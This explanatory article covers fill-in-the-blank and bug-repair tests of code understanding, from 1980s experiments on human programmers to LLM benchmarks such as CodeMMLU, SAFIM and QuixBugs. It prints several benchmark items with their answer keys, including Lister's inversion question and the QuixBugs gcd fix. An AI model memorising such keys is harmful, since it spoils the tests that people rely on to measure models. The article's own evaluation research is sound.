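# Fill-in-the-blank and bug-repair tests of whether language models understand code

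## What these tests ask, and their origin in tests of human programmers

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, including public source code, by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The surprisal of a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so unusual code has high surprisal and routine code has low surprisal. Developers usually train the model further, partly by rewarding it for code that passes tests, so its training also depends on what code does when it runs. Still, most of the training material is plain text, and a model could write a good deal of working code just by learning which lines usually follow which.

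Fill-in-the-blank and bug-repair tests are meant to show whether a language model understands code. A tester removes a piece from a working program and asks the model to supply it, or gives the model a faulty program and asks for a fix. Psychologists and computer scientists were giving fill-in-the-blank tests to human programmers by the early 1980s, and some of the method's problems first appeared in that work.

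### Text and behaviour

Here is a short function in the programming language Python. Its job is to return the largest number in a list.

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Program behaviour means the outputs and effects a program produces for each input when it runs. Given the list 3, 9, 5, this function returns 9. Changing `>` to `<` is a behaviour-changing edit, because the function then returns 3, the smallest number. Changing `>` to `>=` is a behaviour-preserving edit, because the function now also replaces a value with an equal one, which gives the same answer as before for every list of whole numbers. The two edits look about equally small. Renaming `largest` to `f` and `best` to `q` would make the text look far stranger than either edit does, but would not change the outputs.

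To turn the function into a fill-in-the-blank question, the tester cuts out a span of code, say `n > best`, and leaves a blank. The model gets the code on both sides of the blank and usually a specification as well, which is a statement of what the program should do, in words, examples or tests. In some tests the model has to write the missing code itself. This is infilling, and the tester scores it by running the completed program on a test suite, a set of inputs with expected outputs. In others the model picks from a list:

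- `n > best`
- `n < best`
- `n == best`
- `n > numbers[0]`

The first option is the correct one, called the key, and the rest are distractors. The last is quite a good distractor because it gives the right answer for 3, 5, 9 but wrongly returns 5 for 3, 9, 5.

A repair question gives the model code that already contains a bug. Here, the model would see the function with `<` in the fourth line, along with a statement that the function should return the largest number. It would again either write the fix or choose one.

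Anyone who has seen a few hundred functions like this can answer both questions without working anything out. The function is named `largest`, the loop has the familiar shape, and `n > best` is what goes there. To exclude that shortcut, a working definition can say that a person or model understands a program to the extent that their answers change when an edit changes the program's behaviour, and stay the same when it doesn't. For example, a model asked what the function returns for 3, 9, 5 should change its answer from 9 to 3 when `>` becomes `<`, but should still answer 9 when someone renames the variables.

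This definition leaves aside what goes on inside the model (or the person), and it allows for degrees. It also implies that no single question, however hard, can show understanding, so a test needs at least two versions of the same program.

### Two versions of a Pascal program

In 1982 Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, described a fill-in-the-blank experiment from their group at Yale University. They theorized that experienced programmers know a stock of "plans", stereotyped chunks of program such as the counter or the running total, and use them without noticing. If so, asking programmers about their plans would reveal little, so Soloway and Ehrlich borrowed a method from research on how people read stories. They gave programmers a program with one line missing, deliberately without saying what the program was for, and asked for the line they thought best completed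 it.

The program was in Pascal, a language common in teaching at the time. Without its declarations, it ran roughly like this:

```
for I := 1 to 10 do
begin
    ____________
    if N < 0 then N := -N;
    Writeln( Sqrt(N) )
end
```

The program prints ten square roots, and the missing line has to give `N` a value each time through the loop. The line after the blank makes a negative `N` positive before taking the root. That check would be unnecessary if `N` simply counted from 1 to 10, so the value probably comes from outside the program, and the missing line is probably `Read(N)`.

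The second version had one extra line, `N := 0`, before the loop. A variable that starts with an assignment usually gets its later values by assignment too, so the extra line suggests something like `N := N + 1`, which conflicts with the other clues.

Novices chose `Read` significantly less often in the second version, which had the extra line (chi-squared 5.20, p below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty). The counts work out to 44 of 51 novices choosing `Read` without the conflict and 30 of 45 with it. More advanced programmers chose `Read` about equally often in both versions, but their response times, unlike their answers, showed that they noticed the conflict. They were quicker than the novices on the first version and significantly slower on the second, while the novices took about the same time on both.

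By the definition above, there is some truth in saying that the advanced programmers understood the program and the novices did not. If the missing line is `Read(N)`, the extra `N := 0` has no effect, so a reader who had settled on `Read` had no reason to switch. But the experiment had no specification, and with `N := N + 1` in the blank, the second version also works, printing the square roots of 1 to 10. Its only flaw is that the check for negative numbers becomes pointless, and Soloway and Ehrlich based their argument on an unwritten rule among programmers that one leaves out code with no purpose. So the advanced programmers were better at guessing what the author meant, which is a real skill but a matter of knowing conventions.

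### When the usual line is the wrong one

A second experiment from the same group comes much closer to separating the two. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, took a program that averages a series of numbers and stops when the user types 99999. The difficulty is that 99999 is a stop signal and should not count towards the average. One version of the program handled this in the ordinary way, by starting the sum at 0 and skipping the stop signal with an `IF`. The other let the stop signal into the sum and cancelled it in advance:

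```
Sum := -99999;
____________
REPEAT
    Read(Num);
    Sum := Sum + Num;
    Count := Count + 1
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count
```

Suppose the user types 4, 6 and 99999. The sum goes from −99999 to −99995, then to −99989, and ends at 10, which is correct. But the loop has run three times, so a count that started at 0 would end at 3, and the program would report an average of 3.33 instead of 5. The missing line must therefore be `Count := -1`. In the ordinary version it is `Count := 0`, which is how nearly every counter starts.

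The subjects had completed, or nearly completed, at least two semesters of programming. Of the 47 who saw the ordinary version, 37 filled in the blank correctly, compared with 3 of the 44 who saw the odd version (chi-squared 47.7, p below 0.001). Those three took almost four minutes on average, while the 41 who got it wrong took less than two and a half. Three people is a very small sample, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if the right answer required working through the loop and the wrong one came to mind automatically. Soloway and colleagues also point out that the standard measures of program complexity predict the opposite result, since the odd version is shorter and has less nesting.

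A year later, Soloway and Ehrlich set out the fuller theory in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*. They argued that experts have both plans and "rules of discourse", the conventions for composing plans into programs. One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect its function. The study again used blanks in conventional and unconventional versions of programs, this time with both novices and experts. *Expert Programming Knowledge*, Détienne's survey of this research, reports that the experts did better overall, but the unconventional versions lowered their performance more than the novices'. When the experts went wrong, they tended to give the line that would have suited the conventional version.

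So experience steadied people in the 1982 experiment and tripped them up in the later ones. I don't think these results conflict.

In the first experiment, the extra line made two conventions conflict, and experienced programmers knew which one usually matters more. In the later experiments, the conventional line differed from the one the program's behaviour required, so knowing many conventions was a handicap.

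This is why a blank can measure either kind of knowledge. In most real code, the usual line is also the correct one. On a test built from such code, a reader who works out what the program does therefore scores the same as one who recalls what similar programs look like. The group in the 1983 experiment scored 79% on the ordinary version and 7% on the odd one, so they would have looked competent if the experiment had used only the ordinary version.

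Other studies show how much human readers can infer about a program from surface cues. In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) gave 20 novices and 20 professionals 15 minutes to study a 135-line Pascal program with meaningful names, then took it away and asked questions. The groups scored similarly on the purpose of the whole program, with novices averaging 5.5 points out of 7 and professionals 6.15. The gap was wider when they were asked what two particular procedures accomplished, with novices averaging 2.8 out of 7 and professionals 5.2. Fix and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Nancy Pennington that some less skilled experts guessed at a program's function from cues such as variable names and never checked the guess against the code.

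### Choosing the missing code

The multiple-choice form was also used earlier to test students. In 2001 an international group found that many students could not program at the end of their first course. A popular explanation was that they could not solve problems, but Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004) suspected a more basic problem, that many could not reliably read code. For *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, they wrote twelve multiple-choice questions about loops and arrays (an array is a numbered list of values) and collected answers from 941 students in seven countries. In some questions, students read a complete piece of code and chose its result. In others, they read what the code should do and chose the option that filled a gap in it.

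Question 2 was of the first sort. Its code runs backwards through two sorted arrays to count the values they share. The arrays are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7, which have three values in common, but the loop stops before it reaches the first position in either array, so the count ends at 2. Someone who recognises the kind of program would naturally answer 3. Overall, 65% of students answered correctly, while about 30% of those in the third quarter of the class by total score chose 3.

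Question 8 is of the second kind. It defines an inversion as any pair of numbers in an array, adjacent or not, in which the earlier number is larger. It lists the ten inversions in the example 4, 5, 6, 2, 1, 3, then shows incomplete Java code that should count the inversions in any array `x`.

The code sets a counter to zero and then runs one loop inside another. The outer loop's header is `for ( int i=0 ; i<x.length-1 ; i++ )`, so `i` stands for each position in the array in turn, except the last. The inner loop moves a second position, `j`, through the array, but its header has been replaced by `xxxxxx`. Each time round the inner loop, the code adds one to the counter if `x[i]` is larger than `x[j]`.

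The student has to choose what replaces `xxxxxx`. The table lists the four options and the count each one produces for the question's example and for the array 1, 2, 3, which has no inversions.

| Option | Replacement | Count for 4, 5, 6, 2, 1, 3 | Count for 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | `( int j=0 ; j<x.length ; j++ )` | 13 | 1 |
| b | `( int j=0 ; j<x.length-1; j++ )` | 10 | 1 |
| c | `( int j=i+1; j<x.length ; j++ )` | 10 | 0 |
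| d | `( int j=i+1; j<x.length-1; j++ )` | 7 | 0 |

The correct answer is c. The inner loop must start just after position `i`, so that it compares each number only with later ones, and it must run to the end of the array. Option a is wrong because it loops over the whole array and so also compares each number with earlier ones. It is the most conventional of the four options, and probably the first loop over an array that these students saw. Option b is also wrong, but it happens to produce the correct result, 10, on the example in the question, so a student who checked it only against that example would have accepted it.

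Of the students who attempted Question 8, 51% answered correctly. About 80% of the top quarter did, compared with 47% of the second, 30% of the third and 20% of the bottom quarter, which is worse than blind guessing. In every quarter, the most popular wrong answer was the one that stops the inner loop a step early, with `j<x.length-1`, not the plain sweep. Lister and colleagues suggest that students either knew that the last position is `x.length-1` but overlooked that `<` excludes it, or copied the condition from the outer loop printed just above. One student admitted to copying, saying of the chosen option that "it would be the same". So the surrounding text misled at least some students, much as `N := 0` had misled the Yale novices.

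Students who wrote out the variables' changing values step by step on scratch paper were very likely to get a question right, while those who wrote nothing were right half the time. This does not prove that tracing caused the success, since better students may be more inclined to write things down, but it is consistent with the slow, correct answers of 1983.

Students generally found the missing-code questions harder than questions that asked them to predict results. Question 9 was the one clear exception, with 73% answering correctly. Multiple choice also slightly raises the scores of weak code readers, since a student who can eliminate one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

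### Why the format appeals to benchmark authors

This format suits benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, because scoring takes little effort and leaves no room for opinion. Lister and colleagues similarly chose multiple choice partly because a dozen institutions had to mark answers consistently. They also worried that students who had to explain code in words, sometimes in a second language, would lose marks for expressing themselves poorly.

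There is also a theoretical reason, which predates all of these experiments. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, proposed that any account of programmers must cover five tasks: composition (writing a program), comprehension, debugging, modification and learning. They divided a programmer's knowledge into syntactic and semantic. Syntactic knowledge is the detail of a particular language, such as where the semicolons go, which people learn by rote and forget easily. Semantic knowledge is largely independent of language, and ranges from what an assignment statement does to general strategies for sorting and searching. In their model, a reader recognises what groups of statements do and combines these into larger groups until the whole program makes sense, rather than absorbing it line by line.

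Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024) cite this model as the basis for their choice of tasks in *CodeMMLU*, a benchmark of nearly 20,000 multiple-choice questions. The tasks include filling in blanks and repairing bugs. Shneiderman and Mayer treat comprehension as a part of debugging and modification, so a correct repair ought to be evidence of comprehension. But they offered this as a conjecture about people, and it is a weaker assumption for a language model whose training data may contain many faulty programs alongside their corrections. The model also has a weakness when applied to people, because the programmers of 1983 seem to have relied on recognising familiar groups of statements when they read the odd averaging program, and 41 of 44 got it wrong.

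The last reason is doubt about the main alternative, asking a model to write whole programs. Many of the standard exercises have published solutions, and Nguyen Manh and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell from such tests whether a model understands code or is reproducing memorised training data. This problem is known as contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The 2004 student results give some reason to doubt that multiple choice avoids it. The institution that supplied the twelve questions routinely gave its students practice questions, including a slight variation on Question 12. There, 67% of students answered Question 12 correctly, compared with 38% elsewhere, the widest gap on any question.

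## How a fill-in-the-blank question is built and scored

With a working program and a test suite, a tester can automate most of the work of making fill-in-the-blank questions and produce thousands of them. A computer can remove part of the code, generate wrong options and check them by running the code. Nguyen Manh and colleagues made CodeMMLU's 2,129 fill-in questions this way.

### From a solved problem to a question

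Nguyen Manh and colleagues began with about 2,000 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming puzzles. Each problem has a written description, which serves as the specification, and a set of tests. The solutions were in Python, Java and C++. The researchers used a parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, to find the parts of each solution that matter to its logic, such as loop conditions, `if` conditions and statements. They then blanked out some of these at random.

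The correct answer is the code that was removed. A language model wrote the wrong options, or distractors. It was given the whole solution and the location of the line in question, and was asked for three small changes that "still look true". Each change was put into the blank and the program was run on the problem's tests. A change was kept only if the program ran and passed fewer than half of the tests. The model under test is given the description, the code with the blank and the options, and has to name the option most likely to complete the solution.

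One sample question, which they print with its answer, concerns a list of intervals, each with a start and an end. For every interval, the program must find the one with the earliest start at or after that interval's end. Most of the solution is already there, including a function called `binary_search` that does the finding. The blank is in the last loop, and the key is:

```
val = binary_search(i[1])
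if val != float('inf'):
    res[i[2]] = intervals[val][2]
```

One distractor matches the correct answer except that it stores the result in `res[i[2] + 1]`, one place too far along. The other two leave out the first line, so they use `val` before it has a value, and Python stops with an error. A reader can rule out those two by noticing the undefined name. Working out which of the remaining options is correct requires knowing that `i[2]` holds the interval's position in the original list, which a line near the top of the function sets up. But a reader could also answer correctly without knowing this, by rejecting the `+ 1` because it looks odd.

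CodeMMLU also has 163 completion questions, made from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems. The blank is the whole body of a function, and the model sees only the function's name, its description and an example or two. In the printed sample, the function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. One wrong option compares only neighbouring numbers. It gets both examples in the description right because the one close pair, 2.8 and 3.0, is side by side in the list. It would fail on the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 with a threshold of 0.3.

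In the April 2025 version of the results, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 73.3% of the fill-in questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.9% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 54.4%. Guessing would give about 25%. On the completion questions, o3-mini scored 87.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.3%. Newer models have since replaced all three, and scores on these sets vary with the order of the answer options.

### What the tests have to rule out

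A multiple-choice question is fair only if the answer marked correct is right and the other options are wrong. Question 8, the inversion-counting question that Lister and colleagues gave to students, is small enough to check completely. Its four options start the inner loop at 0 or just after `i`, and stop it at the end of the array or one place short.

Option b and the correct answer, c, both return 10 on the question's own array (4, 5, 6, 2, 1, 3), so a tester who had only that array would have to accept both.

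The agreement is a coincidence. Option b skips the last number and compares every pair of the others in both directions. In any pair of different numbers, exactly one is larger, so option b adds one for each pair, whatever its order. Five numbers make ten pairs, so option b returns 10 for every array of six different numbers, even 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which has no inversions.

The other two wrong options also miss cases of their own. The last column of the table covers all 720 orderings of six different numbers.

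| Option | Count for 2, 1 | Count for 1, 2, 3 | When it gives the right count | Orders of six numbers it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | All the numbers before the last are in descending order | 6 |
| b | 0 | 1 | The number of inversions happens to equal the number of pairs that leave out the last number | 71 |
| c (key) | 1 | 0 | Always | 720 |
| d | 0 | 0 | The last number is the largest | 120 |

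The array 2, 1 rules out b and d, and 1, 2, 3 rules out a and b, so together they rule out all three distractors (a, b and d). The question's own array rules out a and d. Any one of these arrays, used alone, would fail to rule out one distractor.

More tests are not necessarily better. Option d would pass a thousand tests if every array were in ascending order, but the single array 1, 2, 4, 3 exposes every distractor because the options return 4, 3, 1 and 0. Random arrays of six numbers would also work well, since option d has a one in six chance of passing each test and less than a one in 200 chance of passing three.

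For each distractor, the test suite needs at least one input covered by the specification for which the distractor gives the wrong output. One such input is enough to prove the distractor wrong. The key has to pass every test, but this never quite proves it correct, because some untested input might still expose a fault. The expected outputs should come from the specification. If the tester gets them by running the key, any wrong output from the key becomes an expected output.

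CodeMMLU's rule that a distractor must fail more than half the tests is stricter than this, and it can exclude good distractors. Suppose the blank is the first line of the function `largest` from the beginning, `best = numbers[0]`. A tempting wrong answer is `best = 0`, which works unless every number in the list is negative. If only one test in ten uses such a list, `best = 0` passes 90% of the tests and the rule excludes it. Yet it is probably the best distractor available for distinguishing someone who has considered every kind of input from someone who knows roughly how such functions begin.

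### Letting the model write the missing code

The most common kind of language model was at first poorly suited to infilling because it writes from left to right, using only the text that comes before. It could continue the first half of a function but could not use the second half.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI solved this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) by rearranging the training data. They cut a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a special marker in front of each piece. With `n > best` as the middle, the model would read `largest` up to the word `if`, then everything from the colon onwards, and then `n > best`. The model still learns to predict what comes next, but by the time it reaches the middle it has seen the code on both sides. To use the trained model, one supplies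 the prefix, the suffix and the marker for the middle, and the model writes until it produces an end marker.

They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), with and without rearranging half of the documents. The models trained on rearranged documents were just as good at ordinary left-to-right writing as those trained without them. Infilling is harder than continuing a text because the model has to stop where its code joins the suffix. A common failure was to continue plausibly from the prefix but run out of room before reaching the join.

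Their experiments also show how much a score can depend on the form of the question. A model trained only with the suffix before the prefix filled 58.6% of single-line blanks correctly when the test used the same order, but 2.3% when the prefix came first. The model and the blanks were the same in both tests, so a difference in knowledge of code can't explain the gap. In another comparison, a model trained only on whole-line blanks correctly filled 58.6% of single-line blanks but 1.5% of blanks cut at random places, which can begin in the middle of a word. A model trained on randomly cut blanks correctly filled 55.7% and 32.1%, respectively.

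The problem persists in chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, tested more than 20 models on blanks from real software projects. On one benchmark, CrossCodeEval, the base version of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, reproduced the missing code exactly 61.9% of the time. The chat version, given instructions in ordinary language, did so 39.0% of the time. When the researchers had the chat version copy out the code around the blank and then write a replacement for it, the figure rose to 56.1%. Changing the instructions recovered most of the difference, so it would be a mistake to read the 39.0% as a loss of understanding.

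With diffusion models, which fill in many positions of a text together instead of strictly from left to right, the tester also has to decide how large a gap to provide. A gap of exactly the right size hints at the answer, because a space for three or four words has room for `n > best` but not for a nested loop. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) therefore reports results with a gap of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every question, and keeps the first line the model writes. *DreamOn* (2026) also gives ordinary diffusion models 64 tokens, but presents a model that adjusts the length itself.

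### Where to cut

Bavarian and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval-Infilling, which consists of the HumanEval solutions with pieces removed. It has 1,033 blanks of a single line, 5,815 of several lines and 1,640 cut at random. All of these blanks come from just 164 short functions, so a model that has learned one function well gets credit for it many times.

A line chosen this way may also not matter. It might print a message that no test checks, in which case almost any answer would pass. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, which presents their benchmark, SAFIM. They took solutions from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and used a parser to find the innermost blocks of code and the conditions that control loops and `if` statements. They replaced each block with code that does nothing,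 and kept it as a blank only if the program then failed its tests. They replaced each condition with "true", "false" or an empty list to loop over, and kept it only if this changed the test results.

One of their examples raises a number `a` to the power `b` by repeated squaring and returns the remainder after division by `m`. The blank is the condition `b % 2`, which checks whether `b` is odd. When `a` is 3, `b` is 2 and `m` is 100, the correct answer is 9. The program returns 27 if the condition is always true and 1 if it is always false, so the blank affects the program's behaviour. But a model may be able to fill the blank without working out that behaviour, because repeated squaring is a textbook method and textbook versions use `b % 2` there.

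SAFIM's third kind of blank is a call to a well-known software library, taken from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. These calls may depend on other systems, which often makes them impractical to test, so Gong and colleagues compared each answer with the original code, allowing for harmless differences such as the order of named arguments. They scored the other 98.25% of the 17,720 questions by running tests. In June 2026, *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) used both SAFIM and HumanEval-Infilling to study what models lose when developers train them to follow instructions.

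A newer benchmark, *Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,951 pairs of correct and wrong completions in seven programming languages. The correct completion is the original code. The wrong one differs only in using a method, argument, variable or import that doesn't exist, such as `df.remove_nulls()`, which looks like a real command for a table of data. The researchers kept a pair only if the correct version ran without error and the wrong version failed with the expected kind of error. The best of 11 openly available models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, filled 84.5% of the blanks correctly.

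They also asked other models to judge the completions, and gave credit only when a model accepted the original and rejected the altered version. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, did so for 92.1% of the pairs. Scoring in pairs fits the working definition of understanding because a model that accepts everything or rejects everything gets zero.

The weakness is in the kind of error. Erfanian and colleagues deliberately left out logic errors and loops that stop one step early, because to detect those they would have needed tests written for each project. All four options in Question 8 run without any error message, so none of its distractors could appear in *Delulu*. A high score mainly shows that a model knows which names exist. That is useful to a programmer, but it is some way from knowing what the code does. (Their comparison of benchmarks also lists SAFIM as one that doesn't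 check answers by running them, which is a mistake.)

### Comparing the text or running the code

The easiest way to score code that a model writes is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the code that the tester removed. Exact match needs no test suite and works on programs that are hard to run, but it marks a lot of correct code wrong. If the blank in `largest` originally held `n > best`, then `best < n` and `n >= best` both score zero, even though they give the right result for every list of whole numbers.

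Some benchmarks soften this with edit similarity, which gives partial credit for text close to the original. A simple version counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length and subtracts the result from one. The wrong answer `n < best` differs from the original in one of eight characters, so it scores 87.5%, while the correct answer `best < n` needs eight changes and scores 0%.

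Both measures reward a model for guessing how the author would have typed the line. Experimenters at Yale had the same difficulty in 1982 when they asked programmers for the line that best completed a program with no specification. Running tests instead removes most of this problem, because any code with the right behaviour passes. However, code that is wrong only on untested inputs also passes.

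Bavarian and colleagues found evidence that the choice of measure matters in practice. Developers usually track a model's progress during training by its average surprisal on text it has not seen. When Bavarian and colleagues cut up the documents at a different stage of data preparation, this average improved by only about 0.001 per token, but the share of blanks that the models filled correctly, as judged by tests, rose consistently at every model size. They had also rearranged only half of their training documents, because their early experiments relied on surprisal alone, when rearranging 90% would have given better infilling.

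Exact match is now used mainly in tests built from whole projects. On CrossCodeEval, Zhang and colleagues' best exact-match score with Claude 4 Sonnet was 60.8%, with an edit similarity of 87.2%. Some of the gap between those figures must come from correct code written differently, and some from small errors that break the code, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

Zhang and colleagues published these results in 2026, but the models they tested are fairly old. One reason is that infilling has become a specialised job for small, fast models inside code editors. According to Sagtani, Mehrotra and Liu (2025), in *Improving FIM Code Completions via Context & Curriculum Based Learning*, a completion has to appear within half a second, because after that the programmer has probably typed the next character. The results are therefore little guide to how well the strongest models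 of late 2026 could fill the same blanks.

Zhang and colleagues also planted errors in the five lines around each blank. Models using the standard prefix-and-suffix format then scored 0.0% by exact match. But that format only lets a model write inside the blank, not correct the lines around it, so these models would have scored badly even if they had detected every error. Models that could rewrite the surrounding lines scored between 14.0% and 33.0%.

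### Which blanks depend on the rest of the program

In `largest`, a reader could fill in `return best` after a glance at the lines above it, because the name `best` is already there and the function has to return something. The first line, `best = numbers[0]`, is harder, because the loop below looks just as natural after `best = 0`. To reject `best = 0`, the reader has to think of a list of negative numbers and trace the code to the end.

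Sagtani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. They recorded which suggestions programmers accepted and kept for at least 30 seconds in Cody, a coding assistant. Programmers accepted return statements more often than average, and `if` statements and function calls less often. Acceptance isn't the same as correctness, but their explanation is plausible. They suggest that a return statement usually reuses names from a few lines earlier, while a call may depend on definitions in several other files. In one of their examples, the last argument of a call had to be a country code stored inside a user's location. The layout of that information was defined in a different file, and a model with about 7 billion parameters got the argument wrong.

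Testers can measure how much a blank depends on distant code by withholding some of it. Gong and colleagues include a version of each SAFIM question that leaves out everything after the blank. If a model does as well on that version as on the full one, it didn't need the missing code. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) describes a competition held that year. The organisers instead gave contestants a whole project with a blank in it and asked them to select the material that would best help three models fill the blank.

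A model can fail to fill in the blank correctly even when the prompt contains the code it needs. When Sagtani and colleagues put the relevant code from other files directly into the prompt, the same 7-billion-parameter model exactly matched the original in only 35% of Python cases and 51% of cases in C#, another programming language. A model with about 1 billion parameters did so in 18% and 25%. The true success rates were probably somewhat higher, because exact matching rejects correct code that is written differently from the original.

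Still, a blank that depends on another file may only require looking something up. Once a model has found the definition containing the country code, it has nothing left to work out. Question 8 takes more thought, though it fits on a single page. In the averaging program of 1983, nearly everyone filled in the blank wrongly, even though the decisive clue, `Sum := -99999`, was on the line directly above it.

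## How a bug-repair question is built and scored

To build a repair question, a tester needs a faulty program, a specification and a way of checking answers, which is nearly always a test suite. The tester also decides how much help to give, such as whether to say where the fault is. These decisions affect scores a lot. In one comparison, the same model fixed 45.5% of the bugs in one collection and 5.7% of those in another.

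### Where the bugs come from

*QuixBugs* (Lin, Koppel and colleagues, 2017) is a widely used set of 40 buggy Python programs, with Java translations, taken from a recruitment game. The start-up Quixey ran the game from 2011 to 2013, offering programmers $100 to fix a short program in one minute. Each program has a bug on a single line, and the paper sorts these bugs by type. Six programs have two variables swapped, five have the wrong comparison operator, and another five use the wrong variable.

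One of the programs finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when `a` is divided by `b`. Given 12 and 8, the function calls itself with 4 and 8, then repeats that call and never finishes. The last line should be `return gcd(b, a % b)`, which goes from 12 and 8 to 8 and 4, then to 4 and 0, and returns 4. This is Euclid's method, and a reader who knows it can correct the line without following the faulty version. The other programs are also classic algorithms, and the public *QuixBugs* repository includes corrected Python versions, so a model may have memorized the fix.

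Programming contests supply less familiar mistakes, because their automatic judges reject a great many submissions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, print one from the contest site AtCoder. It is a Java program that checks whether adding two numbers involves carrying a digit. Cut down to the last digit and rewritten in Python, the faulty check looks like this:

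```
def carries(a, b):
    return a % 10 + b % 10 > 10
```

The check is wrong only when the last digits add up to exactly 10, as in 15 + 25. The fix is to change `>` to `>=`. Both operators look natural there, so the solver has to know what the program is for and think of the case where they give different results.

Bugs from real projects are usually harder to repair because the functions are often long, they use names defined in other files, and the specification may be no more than a bug report or a failing test. Developers record every change to a project, so a tester can find a change that fixed a bug and restore the version from just before it.

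The last source of bugs is deliberately breaking working code, by hand or with a language model. This takes little effort, can produce any number of bugs, and leaves the original code as a known fix. But the bugs may not resemble the mistakes programmers really make.

Sun and colleagues tested four openly available models from 2023 and 2024 on bugs from student assignments, contests and real projects. They told the models which function contained the bug, and counted it as fixed if any of a model's attempts was correct. The table gives the results for the best model, DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

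| Source of the bugs | Bugs | Fixes that passed the tests | Correct fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student assignments in C | 297 | 143 | 135 (45.5%) |
| Rejected contest submissions in Java | 563 | 170 | 127 (22.6%) |
| Rejected contest submissions in Python | 563 | 153 | 121 (21.5%) |
| Java projects, older set | 255 | 63 | 44 (17.3%) |
| Java projects, newer set | 228 | 70 | 50 (21.9%) |
| C and C++ projects | 106 | 27 | 6 (5.7%) |

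The Java projects look about as easy as the contests, but the model had 200 attempts at each project bug and only 30 at each of the others. About a quarter of its correct fixes for the Java projects came after the thirtieth attempt, so with only 30 attempts it would have done worse on them. The percentages are out of date because much stronger models have appeared since.

### The steps of a repair

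To repair a program, someone has to notice that it is wrong, find the fault, decide what the code there should do, and write the fix. Repair questions almost always remove the first step, because the tester tells the model that the program has a bug. How much of the remaining work the model has to do depends on what else the tester reveals.

For example, a model that is told which function is faulty can still have to do most of the searching. One of the C and C++ bugs is very similar to a bug in the Java set, but it is in a function of 166 lines rather than 51. All four models failed to fix the bug in the longer function. Of DeepSeek-Coder's attempts, 20% did not compile and 76% changed the wrong part of the function.

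Sun and colleagues also tried to separate explaining a fault from fixing it. They had DeepSeek-Coder write an analysis of each contest bug, then gave the analyses to all four models. On the Java bugs, the weakest model, LLaMA-2, rose from 1 correct fix to 32, but DeepSeek-Coder itself fell from 118 to 63. For the carrying program, DeepSeek-Coder wrongly attributed the fault to the way the code handled numbers divisible by 10, then changed the code to match. So this model could often fix a bug that it could not correctly explain, which makes it hard to treat a correct repair as proof of understanding.

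*A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), since updated to cover 66 repair systems released up to April 2026, warns that two scores reported for the same benchmark may not be comparable. One research group may tell its system where the fault is, while another makes its system find it. Groups also use different versions of a benchmark, allow different numbers of attempts and check the fixes with stronger or weaker tests.

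### Choosing a fix from a list

In CodeMMLU's repair questions, the solver only has to recognise a fix. Nguyen Manh and colleagues made 76 of these questions from the QuixBugs programs in Python and Java. They automatically compared the faulty and corrected versions of each program and used the difference as the correct answer. For the wrong answers, they had a language model propose other fixes to the parts of a program where bugs often occur: return statements, loop conditions and branches such as `if` and `else`.

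For `gcd`, the key would be `return gcd(b, a % b)`. A good distractor would be `return gcd(a, a % b)`, which finishes but returns 12 instead of 4 for the inputs 12 and 8. Another might leave the last line unchanged and change the condition `b == 0`.

The researchers filtered the distractors by running them, as they did for the fill-in questions. This required new tests, which they made by generating inputs automatically and running the code to get the outputs. Any fault in that code would carry over into the tests, but the risk is small with textbook algorithms.

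A list of options makes the task much easier than the one Quixey set. The solver has at most four changes to consider, so it doesn't have to search the whole program, and it can try each change on a small input such as 12 and 8. It can also ignore the faulty code and pick whichever option looks most like the textbook version.

In the 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right fix for 56 of the 76 questions (73.7%), OpenAI's o3-mini for 51 (67.1%), GPT-4o for 45 (59.2%) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for 32 (42.1%). The five-question gap between Claude and o3-mini is too small to show that Claude was better at repair, and o3-mini scored higher than Claude on the much larger set of fill-in questions.

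Some of the published figures for older models are hard to believe. Qwen2 0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters, is listed at 74.74%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No whole number of correct answers out of 76 gives that percentage. Several other older models have the same problem, so their repair scores are best ignored.

### Three questions about each code review

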